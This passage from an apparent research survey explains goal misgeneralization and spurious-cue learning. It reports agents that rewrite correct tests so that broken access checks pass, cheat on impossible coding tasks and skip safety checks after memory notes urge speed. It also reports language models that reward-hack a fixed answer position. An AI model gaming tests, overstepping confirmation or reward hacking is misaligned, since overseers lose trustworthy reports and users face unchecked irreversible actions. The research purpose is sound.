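The same pattern appeared for polynomials up to degree six and for a ten-feature nonlinear task modelled on TabPFN's training data. So a transformer that matches least squares on familiar tasks has not necessarily learned least squares.

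Naim and colleagues identify two causes. The first is a final normalisation step that limits the size of the values from which the network computes its prediction, so predictions level off at a fixed maximum. But a network trained without this step had an even larger error (35.98) on the widest range. The second is attention in the first layer, which concentrated on fewer examples as the query moved outside the training range, until the network was effectively using about two positions in its input. Forcing the network to spread its attention more evenly, either during or after training, did not solve the problem.

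Training longer, widening the training range and encoding the numbers differently changed the size of the errors, but the networks still failed. They were fairly small, and larger networks may work over a wider range. On Waterbirds-severe, the transformer similarly handled a moderate change but failed as the planted vector grew.

### What the training tasks have to contain

Variety in the training data can determine which procedure a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves this for a one-layer transformer that has to find an earlier occurrence of a special symbol and copy what followed it. The network learns this general procedure if the distance between the two occurrences varies enough across training sequences. Otherwise, it learns to copy from a fixed position and fails on new sequences.

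The training tasks have to vary the form and strength of the spurious features as well as the categories being classified. The iNaturalist tasks changed the categories and the affected positions every time, but always created the spurious feature the same way. A developer would need to add shifts of all the numbers at once, features of very different sizes, and contexts with several spurious features. Naim and colleagues' results suggest that the procedure will still have limits, so tests should go beyond the training range to find them.

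The correlation must also fail in the training queries about as often as it will fail when the model is used. If the queries are drawn equally from all subgroups, the transformer learns to ignore the background even when using it would help.

Finally, the context has to contain some sign of which feature is spurious. In the iNaturalist tasks, the planted feature had exceptions in 10% of cases while the animal's other features had none, so a transformer could succeed by relying on the more reliable features. The same rule would fail on the coloured digits used to test invariant risk minimization, where colour matches the training labels more often than the digit's shape does. Labelling the subgroups in the context avoids this problem, but the user must already know which feature is spurious.

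Several labelled groups in one context could provide the sign without that knowledge. A suitable training task would show patients from a few named hospitals, let the spurious correlation differ between hospitals, and draw the query from a hospital not in the context. None of these experiments did this. Harutyunyan and colleagues used one source per context, Gupta and colleagues used one group at a time, and Phua used two groups that the model could not tell apart. The synthetic tables behind TabPFN-3.5 come closer, since their test rows belong to a different group from the training rows. But they would teach a model to compare groups only if the correlations, not just the averages, differ between synthetic groups.

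## Is following a coincidental cue a case of goal misgeneralization?

Following a coincidental cue can lead to goal misgeneralization, but most of the errors described so far don't qualify because the models only made predictions. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background gives wrong labels when the backgrounds change, whereas a system that takes actions can make a similar mistake about what it is supposed to achieve.

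### The agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

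An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it anyway on its way to the end. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the moved coin 55.5% of the time, and an agent trained in the usual way got it 59.1%. The second agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour there still looks goal-directed. For the second condition, they compare two probabilities of the agent's path τ:

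p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) p(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) p(d).

The first probability is an average over reward functions R that the agent might be trying to maximise. The second is an average over "devices" d, which are fixed rules that react without aiming at anything. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first probability is larger. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a probability above 0.999 of being an agent, while a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07.

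The result depends on which goals and rules we consider likely beforehand. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for the grid world, and they note that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. In CoinRun, "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" is a fairly short rule, so a prior that favours short rules might lead us to classify the agent as a device. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was following a direction rather than trying to reach a place.

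Goal misgeneralization also differs from a misspecified reward, which lets a system score well while doing something its designers don't want. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, and the agent earned less of it when the coin moved. The two problems can be hard to tell apart in practice. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses InstructGPT, a language model that was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave advice on robbing a grocery store. The people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so such advice might have scored well in training, which would make this a case of a misspecified reward rather than the misgeneralized goal it resembles.

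### Two cases of learning from context

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that does not need a prior. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting but fail at it, and its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal. The paper counts a system as capable if a little further tuning would make it do the task well.

One of Shah and colleagues' agents has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. During training, it learned to follow a partner that always knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and collected one penalty after another. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is simply a loss of ability.

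The agent could observe the penalties, so its context contained evidence that the partner was unreliable. But no training episode had included a bad partner, so training had never rewarded the agent for looking for one. Transformers trained without structural breaks had a similar problem when a relation changed within the context.

The other case uses the language model Gopher with no change to its weights. The prompt contained solved dialogues in which the model evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of x and y. Every example had two unknowns. The model correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when an expression had none, it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer.

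Because the examples shared a feature, "ask for any values you don't know, then answer" and "ask the user something, then answer" described all of them equally well. However, few people would call the second description a goal, and the mistake took only a moment of the user's time. The case shows that examples in a prompt can produce the pattern, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous the pattern is.

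### From a shared cue to a wrong goal

The argument that connects spurious correlates to misgeneralized goals has four steps:

1. The examples share some structure, so several goals fit them.
2. The learner settles on one of these goals.
3. A shift in the situation separates them.
4. The learner keeps its abilities, so it pursues the wrong goal effectively.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that occurs in training. The paper proves that training in such an environment can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Hindsight Neglect, the prompt about lucky bets, is ambiguous between two rules in the same way.

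Goal misgeneralization can occur without full ambiguity, though. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys in mazes. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were worthless. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese. Even when the cheese's position varied within the upper right part of the maze, so that going to the corner no longer always worked, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

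Whether a shift separates the goals depends on where people use the system. An agent that runs to the end of the level will do well as long as the coins stay there. Experiments can test the other two steps, which are claims about the learner.

### Does the learner settle on one goal?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most of them on two different objects in succession. When these agents were put in new mazes with two objects, shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did, the opposite of Langosco's result. The studies used different objects and training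 settings, so neither shows which feature agents follow in general.

The choices were still consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training did nothing to ensure this consistency, because no agent had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have.

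Fine-tuned classifiers behave in a similarly regular way. When Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, is fine-tuned on only Spanish computer code and English prose, it learns to sort texts by language and then misclassifies English code and Spanish prose. Across 37 features paired in this way, a single strength per feature predicted which of the two a fine-tuned classifier would follow, with 92.4% accuracy on held-out pairs. Lying and sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn to detect something else that happened to accompany them. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it.

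Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice among these goals was often inexplicable.

An ideal learner could remain uncertain about which goal is right. Suppose a user has told an agent to skip confirmation during a routine task, and the agent now faces an irreversible action. Let q be the probability that the permission covers this action too. If asking loses 1 unit of utility and a wrong action loses 1,000, acting without asking has an expected loss of 1,000(1 − q), which is lower than the loss from asking only if q is above 0.999. An agent that acts anyway either is far too certain about what the user wants or doesn't weigh the losses. Ambiguous examples alone would not lead a careful agent to do this.

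### Does ability survive?

CoinRun is a clear case of goal misgeneralization because the agent has to avoid obstacles wherever it is going. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, compared with 82% without the biased training.

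The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so Mishra and colleagues could check whether the models still solved the problems. Llama's reasoning reached the right number but ended in a wrong choice in 16% of all cases according to a numerical check, and in 29% according to another language model used as a judge. Since 69% of Llama's answers were wrong, correct reasoning preceded 23% to 42% of its errors. For Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods gave 19% and 66% of all cases, so estimates of how much of the ability was still visible differ widely. The larger Qwen2.5 models (7B and 14B) mostly still answered correctly.

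After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, some models recovered almost completely, but others kept a strong bias toward A. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a quick recovery is evidence that the model had the ability all along. It is harder to say that these models competently pursued another goal, because choosing A takes no competence.

The rule also carried over to other questions. Mishra and colleagues wrote one prompt that offered a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The biased version of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. Anyone who tested only the prompt with the harmful option as A would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned a preference for harm.

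### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

The forecasting models that treated an association as an effect show why the distinction matters. In the advertising example, a regression estimated the effect on sales at 1.43 when it was really 1. A planner using this forecast to maximise profit would buy advertising at 1.2 per unit and lose 0.2 on each. It would have the correct goal but a false belief about advertising. If someone told it the true effect, it would stop buying.

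The forecaster has no goal in this sense. It outputs a number and does not act to bring about an outcome, so the confounding gap measures an error in prediction. The same applies to a tabular model that uses a hospital's equipment offset.

Supplying the missing fact is a useful test for agents too. The agent with the bad partner kept following it despite receiving penalties, which suggests that more than a false belief was involved. The test is not conclusive, because an agent may fail to learn from the correction.

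Some language agents may act without any settled goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, with a desk nearby. The context suggests putting the book on the shelf, whether or not the user wants it there. The paper found that current models make such choices without establishing that they serve the user's goal. Adding a penalty during training made the models more sensitive to the task and more successful in new situations.

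In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always succeeded in a grid world where it needed a key to open a door. A key also influenced its behaviour when there was no door. This resembles the maze with too many keys, but here the habit probably came from the model's general training text, in which keys usually matter.

### Agents that infer what their user wants

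The closest in-context case of goal misgeneralization is an agent that must infer a user's wishes from earlier interactions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. In one experiment, a user asked for a routine coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and added something like "you should prioritize speed here". The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. A judge classified 77% to 99% of these notes as standing goals, depending on the model. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to the task at hand.

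In new sessions, the agents faced simulated high-stakes tasks in which asking the user or running an optional check would have revealed a problem. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the check in less than 1% of cases. With its note about speed, it acted without the check in 51% to 72% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13% to 28%. The system prompt included an instruction to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

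Another experiment is closer to the problem of grouped examples. In ten sessions, an agent repaired a failing software test. Each time, the program was correct and the test was out of date, so updating the test was the right solution. The agent then met 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program, a safeguard such as an access check, was broken. The table shows how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault:

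| Model | No memory | Full record of the ten sessions | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

With the full record, most models did not follow the coincidental rule. The record explained that each repair was made because the program's developers had changed its behaviour on purpose. That condition made the repairs correct, but the notes often left it out and kept only an instruction to update the test whenever it disagreed with the program. The agents then applied this rule competently. In most cases they rewrote the test to expect the faulty result, just as they had rewritten tests when the change was deliberate.

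Agents sometimes acted unsafely even with the full record. When users had told them to stop asking for confirmation, the record alone raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to about 33% on tasks where it should have asked. With its own notes, the rate was about 80%.

The percentages in the table are less precise than they look. Each figure in the last column comes from 600 runs, but these used only six notes per model, and runs that share a note aren't independent. Opus 4.8's rate was 8% after five sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, and this variation may come mostly from differences between notes. Fable 5's result with the full record is uninformative because a safety filter ended 91% of those sessions. Liang, Fisac and colleagues designed the high-stakes tasks to bring out harmful behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

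Newer models did not always do better. ImpossibleBench is a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the repair sessions raised the rate of cheating by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 for Opus 4.8, but by only 1 for Fable 5, the strongest model tested.

### Examples that separate the goals

The most direct remedy is to include cases where the goals lead to different actions. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels was surprisingly effective, greatly reducing the problem. If running to the end collects a randomly placed coin about 55% of the time, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in only 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of training levels.

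When such cases are very rare, training can select for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects levels with high regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and what the agent earns. An agent that follows the wrong goal has high regret exactly on the levels where the two goals require different behavior, so it trains on those levels more often. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, this worked when only 1% of the levels separated the goals, while random sampling produced agents that followed the wrong one.

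Recognizing the ambiguity does not always prevent goal misgeneralization. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 an agent's routes through such mazes. In 80% of queries, its responses noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then used GPT-4's preferences between routes as a reward and continued training the agent in the original mazes. This helped when the cheese's position varied somewhat, but not when the cheese was always in the same corner, because the new reward could not distinguish the two goals there either.

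Unlabelled examples can also reveal an ambiguity. An agent in *CoinRun* learned to go for the coin after further training on levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no reward on those levels. Such levels show that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but information about which one the designers care about has to come from elsewhere.

A person can show a robot which cue matters by changing the scene. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, studied a robot arm that should not pass over a laptop. The usual way to correct a robot is to push its arm aside. But if a cup stands next to the laptop, the push moves the arm away from the laptop, the cup and that part of the table, and any of them could be the reason. In the new method, the robot repeats its movement while the person moves objects until the movement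 is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, neither the cup nor the table can explain the correction.

Ngui and colleagues trained several small networks on such corrections. With pushes alone, none linked the preference to the laptop, and all learned to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had been. With edited scenes, one network, whose inputs described the arm's position relative to each object, learned a preference close to the true one. Two more flexible networks learned to avoid too wide an area, and an existing method could not link the preference to the laptop at all. So informative examples help only if the learner can represent the difference they show.

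The edit works like an experiment because it changes one candidate cause and holds the rest fixed. However, Ngui and colleagues generated the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. A real person might put the cup away as well, which would bring back the ambiguity.

### Is this only shortcut learning?

Machine learning researchers already use the term "shortcut learning" for learning rules that work on the training data and fail elsewhere. One could object that "goal misgeneralization" is a more alarming name for the same failure. Shah and colleagues make this objection easier to raise by counting image classifiers that rely on spurious correlations as examples of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge the resemblance and describe both problems as competent behaviour that fails in a new setting.

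They reply that the consequences differ. A system that loses its abilities can cause accidents, but one that keeps them can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. The remedies also differ. More practice with obstacles would help an agent that gets stuck, but it would only get the CoinRun agent to the wrong place faster.

The word "goal" is useful if it helps predict behaviour that a list of learned reactions would not, which is partly an empirical question. Brown and Young's scores are modest evidence that it does, because they predict choices between pairs of objects left out of the fit. A stronger test would be to block an agent's usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same end. A forecaster or a classifier has no route to block, and "shortcut learning" describes its failure just as well.
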